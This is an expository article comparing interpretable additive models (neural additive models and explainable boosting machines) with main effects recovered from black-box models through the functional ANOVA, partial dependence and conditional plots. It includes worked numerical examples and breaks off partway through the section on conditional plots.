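# Additive models that are interpretable by design and the main effects recovered from black-box models: how well they agree and what they miss

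## What is a feature effect, and what are the two ways to get one?

Much of applied machine learning works on tables. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, a patient or a district of California. One column holds the outcome, and the others hold features, such as age, income or the number of rooms in a house. The task is to predict the outcome for new rows from their features. Banks and hospitals may have to justify decisions that use these predictions, so they often want to know how a prediction changes with each feature.

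A feature effect is a curve that plots a feature's contribution to the prediction against the feature's value. In a model of income, for instance, the curve for age might rise through the twenties and thirties, flatten out, and drop at retirement.

Feature-effect curves come from two kinds of model. An additive model predicts by summing one curve per feature, so the curves make up the model. A black box, such as a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of boosted decision trees, combines its features freely, so its curves have to be computed after training. Comparing the two kinds of curve requires an exact definition of each.

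### The additive model and its link function

An additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a row with features x₁ to xₚ, and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, the curve for one feature. The function g on the left is the link function, which sets the scale on which the contributions add up.

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) gave the class its name in *Generalized Additive Models*, usually abbreviated to GAM. They replaced the straight line that linear regression fits for each feature with a smooth curve estimated from the data. The curves can be splines, polynomials or neural networks (*Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, 2025). A neural additive model (NAM) uses a small neural network for each feature, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses many shallow trees. In all of these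 models, each feature appears in only one term, so changing x₁ from one value to another shifts the sum by the same amount whatever the values of the other features.

The formula does not determine the shape functions uniquely, because adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. Hastie and Tibshirani therefore require every shape function to average zero, and the constant b captures the overall level. The height of a curve at a given value is then the feature's contribution relative to its average contribution.

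For a numerical outcome such as a house price, g usually leaves the expected value unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of unrestricted curves can take any value. The standard solution is the logistic link, g(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], which converts the probability to log-odds, and these can be any number. The curves of an additive classifier therefore have log-odds on their vertical axis. A contribution of +1 multiplies everybody's odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting value. It raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

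Whether a function is additive depends on the scale of its output. A classifier whose log-odds are a sum of curves will show interactions on the probability scale, because the effect of one feature in percentage points depends on the values of the others. A change of scale can also remove interactions, as when taking the logarithm turns the product of two positive features into a sum. *Efficient optimization of expensive black-box simulators via marginal means* (2025) relies on this to optimise functions that are close to additive after a transformation. The use of such transformations in statistics goes back to Box and Cox in 1964. Because of this dependence on scale, an additive classifier's curve in log-odds will differ from a black box's curve in probabilities even if the two models make identical predictions.

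### Constrain first, or decompose afterwards

One way to get a feature effect is to constrain the model before training. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes this as a restriction on the structure of the network. The curves come directly from the trained model and reproduce its predictions exactly, so they are native effects. The constrained model cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A GA2M can represent some of them by adding functions of selected pairs of features, which can still be drawn as surfaces or heat maps. A footnote in *Neural Additive Models* cautions that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are.

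The other way is to train a model without constraints and then decompose it. The black box still makes the predictions, and the analyst computes main-effect curves, called recovered effects, by averaging its outputs or fitting a simpler model to them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) argue that low-dimensional summaries of a complicated model can mislead, and that a simpler stand-in is only an approximation that may not be "true" to the original. They would accept a small loss of predictive performance for a model that is readable from the start. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) documented that when the black box is not additive, recovery methods differ in how they handle the part that additive curves can't fit, so they can return different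 curves for the same model.

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, observe that both ways of getting a feature effect rely on additive decompositions, either by building the predictor in additive form or by imposing that form on a finished predictor. They criticize both because they think additive decompositions fail when interactions are strong. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, view this shared reliance more favorably and treat one decomposition, the functional ANOVA, as the common mathematical object behind additive predictors and additive explanations.

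### The functional ANOVA

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) was first used on experiments laid out in a grid. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces it to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923. A set of lecture slides, *Sobol' indices* (2016), gives an example with potato results for three fertilizers and four varieties. The grand mean of the twelve cells is 123. The third fertilizer averages 19.4 above the grand mean and the first variety averages 1.1 below it, so adding these main effects to the grand mean gives 141.3 for the pair. The actual value is 151.8. The difference of 10.5 is the interaction, the part of the cell's value that the separate effects of fertilizer and variety don't account for.

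The functional ANOVA does the same to a function of continuous features, such as a black box's prediction on some chosen scale. It writes the function as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

with one term for every subset of the features. That makes 2ᵖ terms, or 1,024 for ten features, though the hope is always that most of them are negligible. If the features are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the rest, each term has an explicit formula:

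- The constant is the average prediction: f₀ = E[f(x)].
- A main effect is the average prediction with one feature held at a given value, less the constant: fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(x) | xⱼ] − f₀.
- A pairwise interaction is the average with two features held, less everything already accounted for: fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[f(x) | xⱼ, xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀.

Higher-order terms follow the same pattern. To get the term for a set of features, Owen subtracts from f the terms for all smaller subsets of that set and averages what remains over the features outside it. Liu and Hiabu note that the partial dependence plot, which averages a model's predictions while holding one feature fixed, is by this definition the constant plus that feature's main effect.

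The subtractions give the terms a useful property. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values its other features take. Now take two different terms and multiply them together. Some feature must belong to one term and not to the other. Average the product over that feature first: the term without it stays constant, the term with it averages to zero, and so the whole product averages to zero. Any two terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances:

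Var(f) = Σ Var(fⱼ) + Σ Var(fⱼₖ) + … + Var(f₁₂…ₚ)

We can therefore calculate exactly what fraction of a model's variation its main effects account for. In the potato table, the fraction is about 80%.

The same property connects the two routes. Let h be any additive function. The difference f − h is the sum of an additive part, which is the gap between h and the main effects, and the interaction terms of f. These two parts are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error of h is the sum of their mean squares. The choice of h does not affect the interaction part, and the additive part is zero only when h equals the constant plus the main effects. The main effects are therefore the best additive approximation to f in squared error. An additive model fitted to f by least squares, with unlimited data and fully flexible curves, would learn the same curves that an analyst recovers by averaging. If f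 has no interactions, the agreement is complete, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that finding a suitable decomposition is difficult only when interactions are present.

This whole argument assumes that features are independent, which they seldom are in real tables. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) describes this requirement as a major limitation of the importance measures derived from the decomposition. When features are correlated, plain averaging also includes combinations of values that rarely occur. Hooker proposed a weighted version of the decomposition in 2007 to control for this.

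Hoeffding is usually credited with extending the decomposition from grids to functions, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, a 1948 paper about the behaviour of a broad family of averages. Ilya Sobol′ reached the decomposition separately in 1969 by expanding the function in a fixed set of simple functions and grouping the terms by the subset of variables they involve. His early name for it was "decomposition into summands of different dimensions" (Sobol′, 2001). In 2004, by Owen's account, Hooker applied it to machine learning, using sums of the decomposition's variance terms to measure what a black box would lose if one dropped every interaction containing a given set of features.

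### A worked example

An example with two features illustrates all of this. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that each of the four combinations has probability one quarter. Suppose a model predicts 0 when both are 0, 2 when exactly one is 1, and 8 when both are 1.

The constant is the average prediction, (0 + 2 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3. When x₁ = 0, the predictions are 0 and 2, which average 1. When x₁ = 1, they are 2 and 8, which average 5. Subtracting 3 gives a main effect of −2 at x₁ = 0 and +2 at x₁ = 1. The model is symmetric in the two features, so x₂ has the same main effect. The interaction is what remains in each cell after subtracting the constant and both main effects.

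| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Constant plus main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 7 |

The variance of the predictions is their average squared distance from 3, which is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9. Each main effect is always 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. The interaction is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1. These variances add up to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, consistent with the identity, and the main effects account for 8/9 of the total, or 89%. The last column shows the best additive approximation to the predictions, which is off by 1 in every cell.

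Even with a share of 89%, the curve for x₁ does not give the right effect for any single case. It rises by 4, from −2 to +2, but in the model, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the prediction if x₂ is 0 and 6 if x₂ is 1. The 4 is the average of these two effects.

The main effect also differs from the matching term in the model's formula. The four predictions are those of f = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂, but the main effect of x₁ has a slope of 4 rather than 2, because part of the product depends on x₁ alone. Averaged over x₂, the term 4x₁x₂ equals 2x₁. The functional ANOVA moves that part into the main effect, and the interaction is what remains of the product, 4(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which is the plus or minus 1 in the table. Hu and colleagues make the same point with |x₁| × x₂, which the decomposition represents as a sum of orthogonal pieces that need not look like the original.

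The curves also depend on how the features are distributed in the data. If the model stays the same but each feature equals 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, cases with x₂ = 1 dominate the average. The main-effect curve for x₁ then rises by 5.6 instead of 4, and the main effects account for 98% of the variance. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states that in general the decomposition of f depends on the probability distribution chosen for the features. A recovered effect therefore describes a model on a particular population, so two analysts who average the same black box over different samples can draw different curves and both be right.

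The same arithmetic gives importance scores. With fair coins, x₁ accounts for 4/9 of the variance if one counts only its main effect, and 5/9 if one counts every term in which it appears. These are the lower and upper Sobol' indices of x₁. They are useful, Owen explains, because one can estimate them without working out the separate terms. To estimate the lower index, one draws many pairs of cases that share x₁ but have independent draws of x₂, and records both predictions for each pair. The covariance between the two predictions is the variance of the main effect, here 4.

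### Fidelity, accuracy and causal effect

The 8/9 in the example measures fidelity, the share of the model's own variation that the main effects reproduce. It doesn't measure accuracy, which is how well predictions match true outcomes, and either one can be high while the other is low.

Ferrere and colleagues report both numbers for a range of models, and the two sometimes differ widely. On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, a neural additive model scored a middling 0.73 on the true outcomes, but the main effects recovered from it reproduced its predictions with an R² of 1.00. The order was reversed on a dataset of superconducting materials, where a boosted tree ensemble scored 0.93 on the outcomes and its main effects reproduced its predictions with an R² of 0.86.

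An explanation with low fidelity to its model can still be closer to the truth than the model is. Suppose that in the two-coin example the true average outcomes were −1, 3, 3 and 7, and that the model had picked up its interaction from noise in the training data. The constant plus the main effects would then predict the averages perfectly, and so better than the model, although their fidelity to the model would still be 8/9. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model does should care about fidelity, because the spurious interaction is part of what the model does. A scientist using the model to learn about the world has more reason to care about accuracy.

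A feature's curve shows how the prediction changes when an entry in that feature's column changes, which is different from the causal effect, the change in the outcome if somebody altered the thing itself. Suppose a hospital model predicts death from patients' records, and one column records whether the patient received a certain strong drug. If doctors reserve the drug for the sickest patients and the other columns capture severity poorly, the predicted risk will be higher for those who got it. This is correct as a prediction, and both an additive model and a decomposed black box could display it faithfully, but it would be a bad reason to withhold the drug. Finding out whether the drug helps requires an experiment, or assumptions about how doctors choose their patients that can't be obtained by fitting a model to the table.

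## How do neural additive models and explainable boosting machines produce their feature effects?

Neural additive models (NAMs) and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use the same additive formula but estimate its curves differently. A NAM trains all its feature networks at the same time, whereas an EBM builds each curve from thousands of tiny decision trees. The estimation method affects how smooth the curves are, how the model divides credit among correlated features, and what an analyst can learn about the curves' uncertainty.

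### One small network per feature

A NAM that predicts mortality in intensive care has one network that receives only the patient's age, another that receives only the heart rate, and so on. Each network outputs a single number. The model adds these numbers to a constant and converts the sum to a probability.

The networks train together by gradient descent. Each step takes a batch of rows, computes the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights of every network in the direction that reduces a loss. *Neural Additive Models* uses this loss, where K is the number of features:

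loss = prediction error + λ₁ · (1/K) Σ fₖ(xₖ)² + λ₂ · (size of the networks' weights)

The middle term, the output penalty, pulls every curve towards zero, so a feature contributes only where the data support it. The last term is weight decay, a standard way to stop networks from fitting noise.

If two features are correlated, such as age and years of work experience, a model can attribute their contribution to either one, or to any mixture of the two, and predict almost equally well. Feature dropout addresses this by switching off whole feature networks at random during training. Some training steps then use the experience network without the age network, and others do the reverse, which encourages the two to share the contribution. But in the published models, tuning set the feature dropout rate to zero on four of the five real datasets and to 0.05 on the fifth, so most of the published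 curves had no protection of this kind against an arbitrary split.

The other innovation in *Neural Additive Models* is meant to help networks learn sharp jumps. An ordinary hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight and passes the result through an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A steep jump requires a very large weight, which gradient descent is slow to reach. The paper tested this with 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, giving each a random probability and drawing 100 yes-or-no labels per point from it. A network of 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data. The network did fit the jagged curve when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch, so it could represent the curve but had trouble learning it.

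The proposed remedy is the exp-centred (ExU) unit, which computes

h(x) = f(eʷ · (x − b))

where f is the activation function and w and b are learned. The slope is eʷ, so adding 1 to w makes the unit 2.7 times as steep. Training starts with w around 3 or 4, which means slopes of roughly 20 to 55. With an activation capped at 1, each unit is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval only 0.02 to 0.05 wide and is flat everywhere else. A sum of a thousand such ramps can follow almost any jagged pattern, including noise, so these networks need strong regularization.

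*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that an ExU unit with a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input and so learns nothing there. But the proof leaves out the shift b. With the shift included, the unit outputs zero for every input below b, and b differs from unit to unit. A weaker form of the objection still holds for capped units, which learn only from the few rows in the narrow range where their output rises from zero to the cap.

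After training, centring shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training rows. If the age curve averages 0.4, centring subtracts 0.4 from the whole curve and adds 0.4 to the constant. A curve can then be deleted without changing the average score.

The final model is usually an ensemble. For each test, the NAM researchers trained 20 networks on different random splits of the data and combined them. Averaging additive models on the link scale gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the members' curves. The published plots show each member as a thin line, so readers can see where the members diverge, typically in regions with few rows.

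### Boosting one feature at a time

Boosting builds a predictor in small steps. Each new decision tree predicts the current model's residual errors, and the model adds a fraction of the tree's output to its prediction. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, a tree may split on age and then on income, which creates an interaction between them. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), each main-effect tree uses only one feature, so the sum of these trees stays additive.

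*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) compared many ways to fit additive models on twelve datasets. Boosting with very small trees, of two to four leaves, performed best on most of them. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, such as "under 50" against "50 and over". Larger trees overfitted. On a dataset about the load on shared computers, the error rose from 2.59 with two leaves to 4.16 with sixteen. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) gave the method its present name, explainable boosting machine, and released it in Microsoft's open-source Python package of the same name as the paper.

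The main-effects stage works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into bins, usually with about the same number of rows in each. The bins stay fixed from then on.
2. Start from a constant. For a numerical outcome this is the average.
3. Take the first feature, fit a small tree to the residuals using that feature alone, multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate, and add it to the feature's curve.
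4. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature, until every feature has had a turn. This completes one round.
5. Repeat for thousands of rounds, and stop when the error on held-out rows no longer improves.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. A patient who died and had a predicted risk of 30% has a residual of 0.7.

### One round by hand

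In this example, a model predicts the prices of four houses, in tens of thousands of dollars. Their average price is 15, so the model starts by predicting 15 for each house. The learning rate is 0.1.

| House | Rooms | Garden | Price | Residual at start | After the rooms tree | After the garden tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 10 | −5 | −4.8 | −4.42 |
| B | 3 | no | 12 | −3 | −2.8 | −2.42 |
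| C | 3 | yes | 17 | +2 | +2.2 | +1.82 |
| D | 4 | yes | 21 | +6 | +5.4 | +5.02 |

The rooms tree can cut between 2 and 3 rooms or between 3 and 4. The second cut, which reduces the squared error more, puts A, B and C in one leaf, with an average residual of −2, and D in the other, with +6. Multiplied by the learning rate, these become −0.2 for houses with two or three rooms and +0.6 for houses with four. The garden tree then fits the updated residuals, which average −3.8 without a garden and +3.8 with one, so it adds −0.38 and +0.38 to the garden curve. After both trees, the sum of squared residuals has fallen from 74 to 53.9.

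After many more rounds, the model fits these four prices exactly. The rooms curve's final values are −2.5, −0.5 and +3.5 for two, three and four rooms, and the garden curve's are −2.5 and +2.5. Both curves average zero over the four houses, and the constant is still 15, the average price. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* fits a real EBM to synthetic data, and its constant also matches the average outcome, to fifteen decimal places.

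Rooms and gardens are correlated in this table, so the garden curve depends on which feature is fitted first, and a small learning rate reduces that dependence. With a learning rate of 1, the garden curve would receive ±2 in the first round if rooms went first and ±4 if the garden went first. With a rate of 0.1, it would receive ±0.38 or ±0.40. Nori and colleagues give this as the reason for the very low rate. They also cycle through the features so that, when two are correlated, the early rounds don't attribute their whole shared effect to one of them.

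The software has since moved away from strict cycling, so accounts that describe EBMs as purely round-robin no longer match its defaults. According to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, InterpretML's reference page for the regression model, a February 2024 release introduced a default of ten greedy steps for every cyclic one. A greedy step boosts whichever feature currently helps most. In the house example, a purely greedy learner would boost the garden four times before boosting the rooms. With unlimited rounds, both procedures would produce the same curves here, but real EBMs stop early, so the order of the steps can affect the curves. InterpretML warns that the change can improve accuracy but may alter the learned curves. The same data can therefore give different curves in different versions of the package.

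### From trees to a lookup table

With the default settings for regression, an EBM trains for up to 25,000 rounds in each of 16 repetitions on different subsets of the rows, so each feature could have 400,000 trees. Every tree for a feature assigns one number to each bin, so one can add up the trees bin by bin and discard them. This leaves a lookup table with at most 1,024 entries by default, and the feature's curve is a plot of that table. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, builds its curves by the same summation.

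The repetitions are a form of bagging, which means fitting a model to many random subsets of the data and averaging the results. The 2012 study by Lou and colleagues bagged 100 trees within each boosting step and found that this made the curves less sensitive to the particular sample. The current package leaves this inner bagging off by default because it slows training. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, a tuning guide, estimates that 20 inner bags would make training about 20 times slower. The package relies on outer bags instead, each of which trains a complete EBM with a different part of the data held out. It averages the tables from these EBMs to produce the final table and uses the spread between them to draw the grey error band around each plotted curve.

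### How pairs enter

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) extended the method to pairs of features in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* and called the result a GA2M. They first trained the main effects until the error stopped falling, then froze them and looked for pairs that explained the residuals. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs, and fitting a full model for each would take too long, so they devised a quick test called FAST to rank the pairs.

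For each pair of features, FAST places one cut on each feature, which divides the rows into four quadrants. It uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction there and calculates the remaining squared error. It repeats this for every combination of cuts and ranks the pairs by their lowest error.

The two-coin model from the worked example on functional ANOVA shows why this works. In that example, the best additive fit left residuals of +1 when both features were 0 or both were 1, and −1 otherwise. A cut on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, because the residuals average zero on both sides of it. One cut on each feature gives four quadrants with average residuals of +1, −1, −1 and +1, which leaves no error.

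FAST is quick because it computes the totals for each bin of each feature in advance. Once it has the total for one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction, so evaluating a combination of cuts takes the same short time however many rows there are. In a test with 10,000 rows and 11 truly interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of them at the top and missed one weak pair. The whole procedure took about 10 seconds, mostly to train the additive model, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week.

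FAST's ranking is not always accurate. With 100 features, it needed a million rows or more to score above 0.7 on a precision scale where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ is nearly a copy of x₁, then x₆ and x₂ will seem to interact too. When Lou and colleagues tested this case, the false pair entered the model, but its weight shrank quickly as boosting continued and the true pair took over. They conclude that a few false pairs do little harm, since an analyst can drop pairs with low weight at the end.

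A separate boosting stage then fits the selected pairs. Each tree splits the data on one feature, then splits each side on the other feature at its own cut point, which gives four leaves. Lou and colleagues search for these cuts jointly because an ordinary tree chooses its first cut without considering the later ones, and after the main-effects stage no single cut is any better than chance. The trees for a pair add up to a two-dimensional table, which one can draw as a heat map.

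The user chooses how many pairs to include, and the defaults vary. The default on InterpretML's reference page is 0.9 times the number of features, whereas its tuning guide lists three times for classification and five times for regression. With 20 features, these defaults give 18, 60 or 100 of the 190 possible pairs. According to the tuning guide, regression models often predict best with 25 to 50 times as many pairs as features, but that is usually too many to read.

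Even when the main effects are frozen, a pair's table can absorb leftover effects of single features along with the interaction. Purification moves these leftover effects back into the main-effect curves. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) note in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* that this limits how far one can interpret a feature's own curve once the model contains pairs.

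### Two variations on the neural design

A NAM can include a pairwise interaction by adding a network with two inputs. GAMI-Net (2021) does this in stages that resemble those of an EBM. It trains the main-effect networks and removes the unimportant ones, then adds networks for selected pairs, and finally fine-tunes all the remaining networks together. A pair can enter only if at least one of its features has kept its main effect. During training, GAMI-Net also penalizes overlap between a pair's surface and the curves of its two features, whereas an EBM would need purification after training to remove that overlap.

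Neural basis models, introduced in 2022, address the cost of having so many networks. All features share one network, which turns a single number into a set of basis curves, and each feature's shape function is its own weighted sum of these:

fⱼ(xⱼ) = aⱼ₁h₁(xⱼ) + aⱼ₂h₂(xⱼ) + … + aⱼ_B h_B(xⱼ)

In a neural basis model, all features share the basis curves h, and only the weights a are specific to feature j. Each additional feature adds about 6,400 parameters to a NAM with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, but only 100 to a neural basis model with 100 basis curves. The model is still additive, so one can still plot each fⱼ.

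### Reading a prediction exactly

To predict the price of house D, the model from the worked round looks up the effects of four rooms (+3.5) and a garden (+2.5) and adds them to the constant, which gives 15 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 21. This sum also explains the prediction. InterpretML's *Group Importances* gives a larger example, in which the prediction is 188.50. The constant contributes about 151.9, blood pressure subtracts about 0.02, age adds about 0.04, and the remaining terms bring the total to exactly 188.50.

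The constant plus all the terms of an EBM or a NAM reproduces the model with an R² of 1 on any data, including rows unlike anything in the training set. There is no approximation error because the terms are parts of the model itself rather than of a second model fitted to it. Unlike the averaging formulas of the functional ANOVA, this sum doesn't require independent features.

The terms reproduce the model's prediction exactly only when all of them are added together on the link scale. If the model contains pairwise terms, the explanation must therefore include their heat maps as well as the one-feature curves. The meaning of a single term depends on the link. Krúpová and colleagues use a logarithmic link for insurance claims, so the effects multiply. A contribution of 0.2 multiplies the expected number of claims by e^0.2, an increase of about 22%, for every driver. Insurers traditionally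 build their tariffs in the same multiplicative way.

### Steps and smooth lines

EBM curves are step functions because a tree assigns the same number to every value in a leaf. Networks with ordinary ReLU units produce smoother curves. The difference can matter because some real effects are abrupt, such as when doctors start treatments at round-number thresholds or lenders apply cut-offs.

The intensive-care model in *Neural Additive Models* used ExU units, and its curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood dips suddenly at 332. The dip is an artefact of how the data was prepared. Most patients never had the measurement, and the dataset recorded the average, 332, for them. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who seem well, so the patients at exactly 332 have a lower risk. A smooth curve would have blurred the dip.

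Lou and colleagues found something similar in 2012 when they compared trees with splines, the smooth curves of traditional additive models. On data on concrete strength, the two methods gave different slopes for parts of the coarse and fine aggregate curves, and the trees predicted better. On spam data, the splines rose or fell steeply in regions with almost no emails, and the tree curves seemed less prone to this.

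A jagged curve isn't necessarily closer to the true effect than a smooth one. On the intensive-care data, NAMs with ExU units learned much jumpier curves than NAMs with ordinary units but predicted equally well, so the accuracy scores give no reason to think the extra jumps are real.

The difference in smoothness between tree and network curves now also depends on settings. ExU units let a network's curve jump, and the current EBM software begins with several hundred heavily regularized rounds that give each curve a smooth basic shape. Averaging over the outer bags smooths the curve further because the bags place their cuts in slightly different positions. Anyone interpreting a small step in an EBM curve therefore needs to know whether it would reappear in a new sample of data.

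### Confidence intervals for EBM curves

The grey band around an EBM curve is only a rough estimate of its uncertainty. By default, each outer bag trains on 85% of the rows, so any two bags share most of their rows, and the spread between them probably understates how much the curve would change with new data. The bootstrap is more thorough. It redraws the whole dataset with replacement and retrains the model hundreds of times, but it is slow, and there is little theory to support its use with boosted trees.

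Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive intervals from a single fit by changing how the trees combine. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to the curve. In their version the curve after b rounds is a moving average:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) · old curve + (λ/b) · new tree

Each leaf of a tree predicts an average of the residuals in it, so the tree's output is a weighted sum of the training data. As the number of rounds grows, the moving average converges, and every point on a curve becomes a fixed weighted sum of the training outcomes, r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + rₙyₙ. If the noise in the outcomes is independent with variance σ², the variance of this sum is σ²(r₁² + … + rₙ²). A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance. The calculation uses bins instead of rows, so its running time doesn't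 grow with the size of the dataset.

Averaging also shrinks the curves. Once they have settled, the fit f equals λ times the residual, which is roughly the signal minus f. Solving f = λ(signal − f) gives f = signal · λ/(1 + λ), which is half the signal when λ is 1. The simplest version of the method therefore scales the curves back up at the end. A second version avoids this rescaling by leaving a feature's own earlier trees out of the residuals when it fits a new tree for that feature.

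Fang and colleagues compared this second version with a bootstrapped EBM on artificial additive data with 1,000 rows. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, so it should be 0.95.

| Features | Coverage, bootstrapped EBM | Coverage, new method | Interval width, bootstrapped EBM | Interval width, new method | Error, bootstrapped EBM | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
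| 5 | 0.290 | 0.951 | 0.386 | 2.609 | 0.514 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.951 | 0.545 | 3.069 | 0.537 | 0.788 |
| 15 | 0.453 | 0.945 | 0.675 | 3.520 | 0.563 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.511 | 0.948 | 0.801 | 3.901 | 0.583 | 1.004 |

The bootstrap intervals missed the truth about half the time or more, so a narrow band around an EBM curve is weak evidence that the curve's fine detail is real. The new intervals have the right coverage, but they are five to seven times as wide, and their model's prediction error is 72% higher with 20 features. On three of four real datasets, the two models had almost the same error. On the fourth, which records matches of the video game Dota 2, the ordinary EBM had a much lower error (0.013 against 0.142), but it took about an hour to train, while the new method took half a minute.

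The figures in the table are for the model's whole prediction. The evidence for single curves comes from a simulation with four features, where coverage was also good. The theory assumes that the true effects have no sudden jumps, but coverage was still good in the table even though one of the artificial effects was a step. The theory applies to numerical outcomes and main effects. Fang and colleagues expect pairwise interactions to be easy to add when they share no feature with another term, but those that do would need new conditions to make the curves unique. The theory also assumes that the true relationship is additive, so it doesn't guarantee the intervals' coverage if the features interact.

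## How are main effects recovered from a black box after training?

Methods for recovering main effects differ in which rows they feed to the black box and in how they average or fit its predictions. If the features are independent, all the methods below estimate the same curves, which are the main effects of the functional ANOVA.

With dependent features, the methods can disagree. The two-coin model used earlier to illustrate the functional ANOVA shows this once the coins tend to match:

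| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |

Each coin still shows a 1 half the time, but the two now have a correlation of 0.6, and the average prediction is 3.6 instead of 3.

### Partial dependence

To find how a model's predictions depend on age, an analyst can set everybody's age to 20, leave the other columns alone, and average the predictions. Repeating this for 21, 22 and so on gives the partial dependence curve. For feature j and value z,

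PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, the other features of row i)

Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in 2001. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, described it as the most popular way to display main effects. The curves need centring before they are added because, as Tan and colleagues point out, each raw curve averages roughly the mean prediction. A sum of ten raw curves would therefore count that mean ten times.

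In the example, setting x₁ to 0 gives predictions of 0 and 2, depending on x₂. Half the rows have each value of x₂, so the average is 1. Setting x₁ to 1 gives 2 and 8, which average 5. After centring, the curve is −2 at x₁ = 0 and +2 at x₁ = 1, the same as for independent coins, because partial dependence uses the overall distribution of x₂ regardless of how x₂ is related to x₁.

A curve with K grid points takes K × n predictions on a dataset of n rows, which can be slow. Apley needed about nine minutes to compute each curve with 100 grid points for a model of 6,000 boosted trees on census data from 30,162 people.

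The more serious weakness is that overwriting one column creates rows that could never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model had no data there, so its predictions may be arbitrary. Apley demonstrated this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁ and the outcome x₁ + x₂². For a 100-leaf regression tree fitted to these data, the partial dependence on x₁ was much too high at x₁ = 0.2, because the average included cases with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ near 1, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were far too large.

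A model can predict accurately and still have this problem. Apley added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on 50 fresh samples. Its cross-validated R² was about 0.97, close to the maximum that the noise allowed, yet many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Suppose the two coins always matched in the data. A model that predicted 10 instead of 2 for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would then give the same predictions as the original on every real case, but its partial dependence would be ±4 for x₁ and zero for x₂, instead of ±2 for both. Partial dependence is therefore not "pragmatically stable", the term Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) use in *midr* for a method that gives the same decomposition to any two models that agree on all cases that can occur.

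Partial dependence recovers the shape of each curve in an additive model exactly, no matter how correlated the features are, because if f = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), averaging over x₂ only adds a constant to f₁.

### The conditional plot

The obvious way to avoid unrealistic rows is to average the predictions only over people who really are 20, then over those who are 21, and so on:

Mⱼ(z) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = z]

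For a continuous feature, the method averages the predictions for rows whose value falls in a narrow band around z. The literature usually calls this the marginal plot, or M plot, even though it uses the conditional distribution of the other features. Tan and colleagues call the name counter-intuitive. The method takes very little compute, since it needs one prediction per row.

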